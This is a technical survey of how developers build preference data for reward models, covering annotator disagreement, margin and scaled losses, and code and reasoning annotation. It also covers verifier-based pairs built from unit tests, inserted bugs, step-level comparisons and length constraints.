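Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a distribution. The researchers divided that distribution into bands: a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and more than 1.5 is a significant preference. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is 1, fewer than 1 percent of annotators should significantly prefer the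 lower-scored answer. If the standard deviation is 2, about 11 percent should. Because each rating falls into one of the bands, the models can train on ties, grades and dissenting votes.

The researchers tested these models by measuring how often each one ranked a randomly drawn diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as Bradley-Terry did. A model that predicted the full spread of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That score is still weak, and a developer who relied on the model to detect disputes would miss many of them.

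### Keeping the strength of a preference

Even when annotators agree on a winner, a binary label is the same for "slightly better" and "much better". Developers have tried to preserve the difference by choosing which pairs to train on or by changing the loss. In the formulas below, the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

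```
plain loss:           -log sigmoid(gap)
near-ties discarded:  -log sigmoid(gap), only for pairs with m of 2 or 3
margin loss:          -log sigmoid(gap - m)
scaled loss:          -m · log sigmoid(gap)
```

| Method | Loss at strength 1, gap 1 | Loss at strength 3, gap 1 | Loss at strength 3, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Near-ties discarded | Pair not used | 0.31 | 0.05 |
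| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

For Llama 3, Meta discarded near-ties and trained the reward model only on pairs where annotators had called the winner "better" or "significantly better". The accuracy of Meta's previous reward model helps explain why. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's helpfulness model predicted 80.7 percent of choices that annotators had called significantly better, but only 54.7 percent of those they had called negligibly better or were unsure about, which is little better than chance.

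Discarding near-ties becomes more expensive as the policy improves. Over 14 batches of Llama 2 comparisons, the share of near-ties rose sharply because both answers were increasingly good. A developer that discards them pays for a growing share of labels it doesn't use, and its reward model isn't trained on close comparisons.

Near-ties also contain some real preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues looked at pairs whose two answers had received the same helpfulness rating on a 1-to-5 scale. In 45.5 percent of them, annotators who compared the answers directly still consistently preferred one.

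#### The margin loss

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2. Subtracting m from the gap between the two scores means the reward model has to separate them further before the loss becomes small. When the gap is 1 and the strength m is 3, the model already ranks the answers correctly, but the loss is 2.13, the same as the plain loss for ranking them wrongly by 2 points.

Meta tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0) for its four levels of preference. Average accuracy was 62.5 percent without a margin, 63.0 percent with the small margins and 62.9 percent with the large ones. The large margins raised accuracy on pairs labelled "significantly better" from 79.1 to 80.7 percent but slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which can disrupt reinforcement learning because some algorithms are sensitive to how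 rewards are distributed. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink as the amount of data grew.

Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from requiring a margin. Two losses that applied the same margin to every pair scored 93.3 and 92.3 on RewardBench, compared with 93.8 for the plain loss. But neither used grades from annotators, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether grades are worth keeping.

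#### The scaled loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by m instead, which amounts to showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. Unlike the margin loss, the scaled loss doesn't require any particular gap between the scores. For a pair with a strength of 3 and a gap of 3, the gradient that pushes the scores apart has a size of only 0.14 under the scaled loss, compared with 0.50 under the margin loss. The researchers also expect scaling to reduce the effect of annotation errors, since people more often pick the wrong winner when the difference is slight. However, if an annotator picks the wrong winner and labels it "much better", the error counts three times.

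They compared the losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, using one set of reward models that started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and another that started from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 before it saw any pairs, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The scaled loss did better from both starting points, which is the best evidence that the strength of a preference is worth keeping. But the advantage is only about a point, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report. Nvidia's team later stopped using RewardBench for HelpSteer3, partly because superficial cues, such as how a mathematical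 answer was formatted, could reveal the right choice.

The advantage also disappeared when the researchers used the three losses to train a policy with DPO. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares a policy's answers with those of an older model, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. The researchers describe the scaled version as the best, but the differences are too small to show that.

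#### Edited, chosen and rejected

Where annotators had edited the winner, Llama 3's reward model learned from a ranking of three responses: edited over chosen over rejected. One way to train on such a ranking is to split it into three pairs and average their losses, as OpenAI did for its longer rankings in InstructGPT. Lambert also describes a loss for the ranking as a whole, based on the Plackett-Luce model. It multiplies the probability that the edited response beats both others by the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one:

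```
average of pairs:  -(1/3) · [ log sigmoid(r_edited - r_chosen)
                            + log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)
                            + log sigmoid(r_edited - r_rejected) ]

whole ranking:     -log [ exp(r_edited) / (exp(r_edited) + exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) ]
                   -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)
```

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the average loss over pairs is 0.25 and the loss for the whole ranking is 0.72. The two losses are on different scales, so the lower one isn't better. Neither formula uses a preference strength of 3, because a ranking records only the order.

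The edited response adds information that a grade cannot. In an ordinary pair, training always pushes the chosen response's score up. Here the chosen response is also ranked below its edited version, which pushes its score down. When the edited, chosen and rejected responses score 2, 1 and 0, the two pushes cancel exactly. The reward model learns that the chosen response could be improved, and the edit shows where. To save computation, Meta put each prompt and all its responses, in random order, into a single training sequence, and found no loss of accuracy.

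### What disappears with ties and dissenters

A reward model can learn from ties which differences don't matter. If one answer uses bullet points, the other uses paragraphs and people rate them equal, the model can learn to ignore bullet points. A soft label of 0.5 would train it to do this, since the loss is then lowest when both scores are the same. Without such examples, reward models tend to favour one answer. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called ties, Zhang and colleagues' majority-label model still gave one answer an average probability of 0.66 of being preferred.

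However, a zero in Nvidia's data is not necessarily a tie. Its annotators had to pick a winner, so a zero means that slight preferences conflicted, which may reflect indifference or a real difference in taste. *Beyond the Binary* makes a similar distinction between prompts that allow several correct answers and pairs in which one answer paraphrases the other. People may care a lot which of two correct answers they get, but few would care which paraphrase they get.

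Filtering out disputed pairs also changes which prompts the reward model learns from. Raters often disagree about creative writing, ambiguous requests and refusals, so these prompts lose more pairs than questions with a clear answer. The reward model then has to extrapolate to them, as with the medical questions that Nvidia left out.

Better labels alone wouldn't protect minority preferences. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one. A reward model trained on soft labels would ideally score the short answer 0.41 higher, which represents the split correctly. But rejection sampling between these two answers would select the short one every time, just as if everyone had preferred it. To serve the 40 percent, the developer has to change what happens after scoring, for example by having the policy ask what the user wants. AI judges may also penalize such clarifying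 questions. Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts in the WildBench benchmark where one model had asked for clarification, and the judge ranked that response lower in five of them.

The dissenting annotator is sometimes right. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for an efficient algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory. One response proposed Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, but annotators without the relevant mathematics could easily believe that either does. Similarly, if three annotators read a program and rate it +2, while a fourth runs it, sees it crash and rates it −3, Nvidia's rule drops the fourth rating and records +2 with perfect agreement.

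## Why do coding and reasoning get preference data of their own?

General-purpose annotation can go wrong in several ways when the answer is a program or a proof. Annotators who didn't run the code can outvote the one who did, many annotators can't follow such an answer at all, and a general model may give them mostly wrong answers to compare. Developers therefore treat coding, reasoning and a few other kinds of task as separate capabilities, each with its own prompts and its own standard of quality. Most of the published experiments concern code, so the case for separate reasoning data rests more on what developers do than on tests of whether it helps.

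### How Meta divided its comparisons

Meta sorted its preference comparisons for Llama 3 into four groups. One group, general English, covered factual questions, requests with precise instructions, and everything else outside the specific capabilities.

| Group | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% | 36 | 271 |
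| Coding | 6.9% | 14.9% | 114 | 463 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% | 47 | 130 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% | 77 | 421 |

Coding prompts were about three times as long as general ones, and the responses were 1.7 times as long, so each comparison took more reading. Reasoning responses averaged only 130 tokens, less than half the average for general ones, so length can't explain why Meta treated reasoning separately. These figures date from before models that write out long chains of reasoning became common.

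Coding and reasoning made up 13 percent of Llama 3's human preference comparisons but 36 percent of its SFT examples. Meta filled much of the gap with generated data, which programs could partly check. It thought intensive human annotation could in theory fix its models' coding problems, but generated data cost less and didn't depend on annotators' knowledge.

Setting aside a share of the data for each capability ensures that a reward model is trained on enough examples of the rarer ones. Meta's figures don't show how rare coding prompts are, because it did not publish the total number of comparisons or how many coding prompts its annotators would have written if they had chosen their own topics. Nvidia devoted 22 percent of HelpSteer3-Preference to code, or 8,857 comparisons, but only 1.1 percent of those, about 97, involved the programming language Rust. At Meta's share of 6.9 percent,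 a dataset of the same size would contain about 2,800 coding comparisons, with about 31 in Rust if the proportion of Rust stayed the same.

In mathematics, the main shortage is of difficult prompts. Meta found fewer valid questions at higher levels of difficulty. It listed mathematical skills and asked people to write prompts for the skills its models lacked.

### Better answers to compare

Suppose a general model solves a certain kind of programming task one time in ten, and an annotator compares two independent attempts. Both are wrong in 81 percent of pairs, and exactly one is right in 18 percent. If the annotator always has to pick a winner, about four labels in five favor the more convincing of two wrong answers. If the model solves half the tasks, exactly one answer is right in 50 percent of pairs, the highest share possible. If it solves nine in ten, that share falls back to 18 percent,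 and both answers are right in 81 percent of pairs, so the annotator mostly compares style.

Meta trained a separate code expert to supply better answers for human annotation of code in the later rounds of post-training. It made a copy of Llama 3 partway through pretraining and continued training the copy on a trillion tokens, more than 85 percent of them code. Towards the end, it trained the expert on long inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, including code from whole software projects. It then applied SFT and DPO, using mainly coding data. Meta trained a multilingual expert in the same way, on text that was 90 percent multilingual, and used it for annotation until the main pretraining run had finished.

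An expert model may make different mistakes from the main model, which is a drawback if the reward model has to judge the main model's answers. Meta partly avoided this problem by also using the code expert to write the responses for rejection sampling on coding prompts, so the reward model was choosing among answers from a model whose answers annotators had already compared. Meta published no experiment isolating how much the expert improved the reward model, so the argument for using it is plausible but untested.

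### Who can judge the answers?

For HelpSteer3, Nvidia required annotators of scientific and technical prompts to have a relevant degree, and those who compared code to have work experience in software engineering. Annotators outside the code group had to skip any prompt that involved writing or understanding non-trivial code, even a request for a Python function that computes the Fibonacci sequence. They also had to skip a pair if either response contained such code. They could still judge responses to conceptual questions, such as how Python differs from C++.

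Wang and colleagues partly credit strict recruitment for the high agreement between annotators. But agreement was almost the same for general prompts (0.896), whose annotators faced the lowest entry requirements, as for science (0.894) and code (0.897), and all three figures exclude dissenting ratings that Nvidia had removed. Wang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would give the same pairs to engineers and to ordinary annotators.

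Experienced programmers also make many mistakes when they compare programs. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested 18 developers on pairs of programs for which a machine could establish the right answer. Nearly all the developers had more than two years of programming experience, and two-thirds had computer science degrees. In the pairs about correctness, one program was a correct solution and the other had failed a thorough set of tests. The researchers measured efficiency by counting the processor instructions each program used, and checked security with software that scans code for known weaknesses.

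Three developers judged each pair of programs, and the majority vote decided which was better. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, about a hundred times as long as the contractors who compared short video clips for Christiano and colleagues. The majority still failed to identify the better program in 15.1 to 40.3 percent of cases, depending on whether they were judging correctness, efficiency or security. They were generally more accurate than AI judges on correctness, but not on efficiency and security. Some developers noted that they could check correctness by testing a program by hand, but needed specialized knowledge to judge efficiency and security.

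None of them reported low confidence for any of the three properties, so asking annotators how sure they are may reveal few of their errors. Careful labelling also takes a lot of time. At 23.4 minutes of combined work per pair, labelling Nvidia's 8,857 code comparisons would take about 3,450 hours.

### What reading a program doesn't reveal

Code that looks right can fail when it runs. Similarly, a mathematical solution can look right but contain one wrong step among many correct ones.

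*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how well AI annotators judge code with and without running it. Each pair contained a correct solution to an advanced programming problem and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. Without running the code, the annotators preferred the correct solution in only 26 to 42 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance. They favored GPT-4's answers, possibly because of small differences in style. With a tool for running code, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 31 to 71 percent, and a stronger annotator's rose from 38 to 72 percent. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better from reading alone.

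*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website where people compare running programs. The site sends each request to two anonymous models, runs both programs and shows the results once both have finished, so that neither model benefits from being faster. Visitors can use the programs and edit the code before they choose one, declare a tie or reject both. In one example, the models were asked for a photo gallery website. The code in both answers looked reasonable, but when it ran, only one produced a working, attractive grid of images.

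Over five months, the site collected about 14,000 conversations involving ten models. Zhuo and colleagues kept about 4,700 votes from conversations in which the visitor made at least two requests and the code ran. They then had 15 AI models predict these votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, including error messages and screenshots. The AI judges could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

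| AI judge | Agreement with votes, code only | Agreement with votes, code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved when they saw the output, and the other two, both InternVL3 models, got worse. InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 60.0 to 42.9 percent on web design but rose from 50.7 to 54.5 percent on problem solving, where the output is more often text. The model may therefore have had trouble with the screenshots.

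BigCodeArena does not directly test whether people judge code less reliably when they can't run it, because all the votes Zhuo and colleagues analyzed came from conversations in which the code had run. They do cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged whether unexecuted code was correct. A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs with and without running the code, and compare both sets of judgements with automated test results.

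The AI judges' improvement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The visitors had seen the programs run, so a judge that sees the output has more of the information behind their votes. Some of that information concerns appearance rather than correctness. One visitor tested whether an event-planning page accepted a date and a link, then complained that it looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colors. Web design accounted for 36 percent of the requests, and a screenshot can help a judge predict which page people will find more attractive even if both work.

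The votes seem fairly reliable. Two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, ran the programs from 470 of the conversations and cast their own votes without seeing the original ones. They agreed with the original votes 80.4 and 86.0 percent of the time, and with each other 83.2 percent of the time. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the task being interactive. Often both programs worked but handled input or error messages differently, and people's opinions depended on what they had tried.

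### What makes one working program better than another?

When both programs work, annotators need some other basis for choosing. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem. The programs in each pair differed in one of four ways: how many comments they had, how much they were split into functions, how their running time and memory use grew with the input, or how readable they were. Three experts judged each pair on a six-point scale.

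In one pair, both programs generated Fibonacci numbers, but one had far more comments. One expert strongly preferred that version, while the other two preferred the one with fewer comments. Both preferences are reasonable, because the choice depends on who will maintain the program and on a company's rules. Before collecting the comparisons, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four qualities.

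AI models are poor substitutes for the experts here. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two styles described in words, then between two programs written in those styles. Many chose one style in words and the opposite in code. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90 percent of the time, but only because it kept picking the option in the same position. When the researchers swapped the order, it never chose the same style as before.

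Liu, Nguyen and colleagues also found that developers often have no shared preference. They took 309 programming tasks, sampled eight solutions to each from the same model, picked the two whose text differed most, and asked three developers which they would use. Only 145 pairs remained after they excluded ties and conflicting choices.

Meta and Nvidia both had separate standards for code. When Meta used Llama 3 to rate training examples, it asked the model about accuracy, instruction following and tone for general English, but about bugs and the user's intention for code. Nvidia asked its code annotators to check whether a program had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established coding style, with Google's published guide as the reference.

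The annotators' written reasons differ accordingly, though not by much. Words about correctness appeared in 62 percent of the notes on science and 55 percent of those on code, compared with 49 percent for general prompts. Words about complexity, such as "simple" and "depth", appeared in 12.5 percent of the notes on code and 8.6 percent of those on general prompts.

Researchers disagree about how to treat code comments. Nvidia wanted annotators to reward them. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues removed them by default from pairs about correctness, efficiency and security, because comments shouldn't affect which program is better in those respects. They also removed comments from some of their own preference models' training data, warning that comments written by a language model can make faulty code "sound right". Both choices are reasonable, since programmers need comments to maintain code but comments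 don't affect how it runs. However, a reward model trained on Nvidia's comparisons will learn something different from one trained on pairs without comments.

### A reward model trained only on code

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on code comparisons by software engineers, but it did worse than expected at picking the better of two programs. They tested it on the coding sections of RM-Bench and of JudgeBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the correct answer of two. The table compares it with reward models trained only on Nvidia's science comparisons or only on its general ones.

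| Training data | Comparisons in the subset | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Science only | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| General only | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% |

The science-only model did better on both tests, with about half as much data. So did models trained on several mixtures of Nvidia's data, including one mixture with no code comparisons. The code comparisons were of some use, since the model trained on them beat the general-only model on RM-Bench.

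The JudgeBench coding scores are less precise than they look. Every one that Wang and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that the coding section has only 42 pairs. If so, the code-only model got 23 right, the general-only model 25 and the science-only model 28. Even so, coding was the code-only model's weakest subject. The model scored 83.9 percent on mathematics and 74.0 percent on general knowledge, the highest knowledge score of any model in the comparison.

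Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators' standards differed from the benchmarks'. Both benchmarks take their coding problems from collections where only correctness decides which answer is better, and the solutions in RM-Bench's collection often lack comments. Nvidia's annotators followed instructions to consider comments and style as well as correctness.

Other results suggest that the code-only model learned to favor long or heavily formatted answers, even when they are wrong. RM-Bench includes easy pairs, in which the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is. Across all subjects, the code-only model scored 94.0 percent on the easy pairs, the best result of any model, but only 52.2 percent on the hard ones, barely above chance. The science-only model scored 90.6 percent on the easy pairs and 70.1 percent on the hard ones. In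 Nvidia's code comparisons, the chosen answers were on average 19 percent longer than the rejected ones, compared with 11 percent for science and 9 percent for general prompts.

The annotators may also have misjudged which programs worked. Nvidia's guidelines did not ask them to run the code, and the developers tested by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues often failed to identify the better program even after studying the code for several minutes. Wang and colleagues did not check the labels against test results, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from a deliberate preference for readable code and how much from unnoticed bugs. If the annotators mostly chose readable code on purpose, the labels are sound and a developer can add other data about correctness. If they mostly missed bugs, some of the labels are wrong and adding data would only dilute them.

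### What a capability label guarantees

A label such as "code" guarantees only that the prompts involve code. It suggests that the annotators were qualified, but a buyer would have to check the entry requirements to be sure. Code preference datasets also differ widely in their criteria for choosing the better answer, and the label doesn't show which criteria were used.

| Source of the comparisons | Who or what decided | Did anyone run the programs? | What "better" means |
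|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code subset | Software engineers | Not required | More helpful overall, including comments and style |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Website visitors and volunteers | Yes | The result they preferred after seeing it run |
| Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, correctness pairs | Automated tests | Yes | The program that works |
| Mokhova and colleagues | Experts | Not needed, as both work | The style they would rather work with |

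The same problem arises in mathematics. An annotator might prefer a solution for its correct final answer, its valid steps or its clear explanation, and a label such as "reasoning" doesn't distinguish between these.

A developer who mainly wants programs that work shouldn't rely on Nvidia's code comparisons alone. Wang and colleagues themselves propose combining them with data about correctness. The comparisons are probably most useful for choosing among programs that have already passed their tests, because a preference for comments and good style then can't lead to choosing a program that fails them.

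## How are pairs made when correctness can be checked?

Developers can build preference pairs about correctness without human judges by using a verifier, a program that checks responses. A verifier can run code against unit tests, compare a final answer with a known one, or count the words in a summary. Developers use these checks to build pairs in four main ways. They pair a response that passes with one that fails, insert an error into a correct response, pair a correct reasoning step with a wrong one, or generate one response with a stated constraint and another without it.

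### From eight programs to five pairs

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built about 300,000 coding pairs from test results. They sampled 16 programs for each question and ran each on about 16 tests. They kept a pair only if the chosen program passed more than 80 percent of the tests, the rejected program passed at least one, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points.

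Suppose the task is a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one, and the developer has ten tests:

```
 1  [1, 2, 3]    -> 2         6  [7, 7, 7]     -> None
 2  [5, 1, 4]    -> 4         7  [4]           -> None
 3  [10, 20]     -> 10        8  []            -> None
 4  [-1, -2, -3] -> -2        9  [2, 9, 9, 5]  -> 5
 5  [3, 3, 2]    -> 2        10  [0, -5, 0]    -> -5
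```

A model writes eight programs:

| Program | How it works | Tests failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the distinct numbers, checks that there are at least two, returns the second from the end | None | 100% |
| B | Goes through the list once and remembers the two largest distinct numbers | None | 100% |
| C | Like A, but crashes on an empty list | 8 | 90% |
| D | Like A, but never checks how many numbers there are | 6, 7, 8 | 70% |
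| E | Like A, but leaves repeated numbers in | 5, 6, 9, 10 | 60% |
| F | Like B, but starts both remembered numbers at zero | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 50% |
| G | Leaves repeated numbers in and never checks how many there are | 5 to 10 | 40% |
| H | Contains a syntax error | All | 0% |

Eight programs make 28 possible pairs, and the two programs have different pass rates in every pair except A and B. The rule keeps five pairs. A and B each beat F and G by at least 50 points, and C beats G by 50. C beats F by exactly 40 points, which isn't enough, and A and B each beat E by the same margin. The rule excludes H because it passes no tests. Zeng and colleagues found that many such programs had only a small syntax error or a missing package.

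Requiring a wide lead in pass rate excludes pairs where a small difference may not mean one program is better. But it also removes the pair of A and C, which would teach the reward model about empty lists, and C is still used as a chosen response despite its crash.

Only 46,618 of the 87,149 questions produced any pairs, but the resulting reward model was still useful. When Zeng and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version to pick the best of 64 programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on coding benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 49.3. Perfect selection from the same programs would have scored 72.3.

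### What the tests miss

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question and proposed about 20 tests for it, many of them wrong. Zeng and colleagues then had a stronger coding model write a solution and deleted every test that the solution failed. This removes wrong tests, but it also removes correct tests that expose a mistake in the solution.

If the stronger model had mishandled repeated numbers, as program E does, the filter would have deleted tests 5, 6, 9 and 10. E passes the other six, so it would get a perfect score. The rule would then choose E over F, although F handles a list like [3, 3, 2] correctly and E doesn't. In *Themis*, a study of reward models for code, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) warn that this kind of circular agreement between models often produces brittle or wrong tests.

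Carefully written tests have gaps too. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, note that tests that make faulty programs fail take a lot of work to create, so a program can pass every available test and still contain bugs. *ACE* (2026) describes training a second model to write harder tests. A test counts as undesirable if every program passes it, as with tests 1 to 3, which programs A to G all pass. Harder tests should make the labels more accurate, provided that their expected outputs are right.

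Tests also restrict which code developers can use to make pairs. Paul and colleagues point out that most real code depends on other files or libraries and can't run by itself. A reward model trained on test results therefore learns mainly from small, self-contained exercises.

### Comparing answers with a reference

When a mathematics problem or other question has a known answer, developers can check each response's final answer against it. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes sampling several responses to each such question and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one whenever the sample includes both. These pairs became part of a training set of about 420,000 pairs.

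*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reference answers to label single responses as right or wrong instead of building pairs. It therefore tests whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer without a comparison. The benchmark contains 3,740 responses from five reasoning models to about 200 hard mathematics problems. Simple rules checked the answers to competition problems, while a model and human annotators checked the other answers, which came in more varied formats. Judges that reasoned at length before answering got 73.7 to 78.7 percent right, compared with 55.1 to 69.1 percent for those that didn't.

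A call to an external tool can be partly right, so the check needs to allow partial credit. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 pairs for the reward model ToolRM. They had five models respond to each conversation and compared the calls with a reference. A response scored zero if it made the wrong number of calls or repeated one. Otherwise, its score was the average share of matching arguments, counting a call only if it named the right tool.

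Suppose the reference call books two seats from Paris to Rome on 3 May. A response that gets only the number of seats wrong matches three of the four arguments and scores 0.75. A response that calls a hotel tool scores 0. Each can be paired with a perfect call as the rejected response, giving score differences of 0.25 and 1.

Li and colleagues dropped conversations in which every scored response was perfect, because there was nothing to compare, and those in which none was, because the conversation or the reference was probably faulty. They then favored complex tasks and balanced the sample across data sources and strengths of preference. However, checking for exact matches can mark an argument wrong even if the tool would accept it, for example when the reference is "Rome" and a response gives the code of Rome's airport.

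### Inserting an error

Sampled programs can differ in length, style and approach as well as in correctness. A developer can remove most of the other differences by starting from a correct program and breaking it in one place. For example, deleting the step in program A that removes repeated numbers turns it into something like program E. The developer then labels the original as chosen and the broken copy as rejected. Because the two are otherwise nearly identical, the reward model can distinguish them only by the missing step.

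To make Code-Preference-Pairs, its developers had a model insert bugs into working code, according to *RM-R1* (2025), which used 8,000 of the pairs to train a reward model. They also swapped broken and corrected versions and removed comments about the errors. A model asked to insert a bug may well label it with a comment such as "repeated numbers no longer removed", and a reward model could then learn to look for such comments instead of bugs.

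Not every change breaks a program. A developer can check by running tests on both versions, though the tests may have gaps, as before. Inserted bugs also may not resemble the ones that models and programmers make by accident. Paul and colleagues found that reward models now do so well on a popular benchmark with manually inserted bugs that it hardly distinguishes between them. Most did substantially worse on real bug fixes from GitHub. The benchmark's programs are also short and well known, so the inserted bugs may not be the only reason it is easier.

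Paul and colleagues used both kinds of pairs in a training set of more than 350,000. To build pairs from GitHub, they took single-file changes and kept those that several language models agreed had one clear purpose. They used the code after the change as the chosen response and the code before it as the rejected one. A language model then wrote an instruction to serve as the prompt. This method doesn't require running the code, but it assumes that the programmer's change was an improvement.

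### One step at a time

Step-level pairs compare two ways to continue the same partial solution. This narrows down where a solution went wrong, which a label on the whole solution doesn't show.

Math-DPO-10K contains 10,000 mathematical pairs, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* as correct steps from long solutions paired with erroneous alternatives. For example, suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20 percent discount, and the problem is to find the original price. The prompt contains the problem and a correct first step, which is that $40 is 80 percent of the original price. The chosen continuation divides 40 by 0.8 and gets $50, while the rejected one adds 20 percent to 40 and gets $48.

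Step-level pairs can also deal with right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A final-answer check would accept this solution, so it could be preferred over one that divides properly but makes a slip at the end. In a step-level pair, the crossing out can be the rejected step. Step-level pairs take more work to make, because a final-answer check can't find the first wrong step, so a person or a capable model has to look for it.

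Reward models can have the same problem when they write out their reasons before choosing. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such models picked the right response but gave reasons that didn't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reward model RRM-32B did this in 59.0 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40.0 percent for the general model Qwen3-14B. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 74.7 and 74.1 percent.

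Training only on which response is better doesn't reliably fix this. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on a mixture that included 8,000 Code-Preference-Pairs and all of Math-DPO-10K. When they rewarded the model only for choosing correctly, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5 percent, but the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons also rose, to 46.9 percent. When they required the reasons to match as well, that share fell to 29.2 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't show this rise when trained on choices alone. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also judged the matches, so some mismatched reasons may differ from Gemini's without being wrong. Gemini itself had by far the lowest share of mismatched reasons, 5.6 percent.

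### With and without a constraint

Many requests include a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. To build a pair, a developer can ask a model to explain how vaccines work in at most 50 words, then ask again without the limit. If the answers have 45 and 180 words, the developer pairs both with the request that includes the limit, and labels the 45-word answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer still has to count the words, because the model may ignore the limit when it is given or happen to meet it when it isn't.

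If every constraint is an upper limit on length, the chosen response is always the shorter one, and the reward model can learn to prefer short answers regardless of the request. The developer can prevent this by adding a second request for at least 150 words. For that request, the 180-word answer is chosen over the 45-word one, so length alone no longer predicts the label.

The check also covers only the constraint. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, notes that a badly written summary passes a check for a 300-word limit if it is short enough. A developer could reduce this problem by having a person or another model compare the quality of the two answers before keeping the pair.

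### Getting bad answers from a good model

Pairs are easy to make by taking the chosen answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, but the answers may be too easy to tell apart. If the weak model's answers are obviously worse, or just recognizable by their style, the reward model soon scores them far below the chosen answers, and further training on those pairs barely corrects it.

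Wang, Lee and colleagues therefore reversed the roles. The weaker model, DeepSeek-V3, answered the original prompt to produce the chosen response. It also rewrote the prompt to be slightly off topic, and the newer, stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 answered that version to produce the rejected response. For example, a question about storing fresh basil might become one about storing dried basil. The stronger model's answer would be fluent and accurate, but wrong for the original question.

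Wang, Lee and colleagues also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work. They combined the generated pairs with human comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 to make a set of 82,000 pairs. Mixing the two probably matters because a reward model trained only on the generated pairs could learn to prefer the weaker model's style. It is unclear how much the method helped, because the published comparisons of reward models vary the underlying language model but not the data.

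Researchers can also measure a pair's difficulty directly. Chen and colleagues had their partly trained reward model judge each pair eight times and kept only the pairs it got right two to six times. The model had little left to learn from pairs it almost always got right, and those it almost always got wrong may have been too hard or mislabeled.

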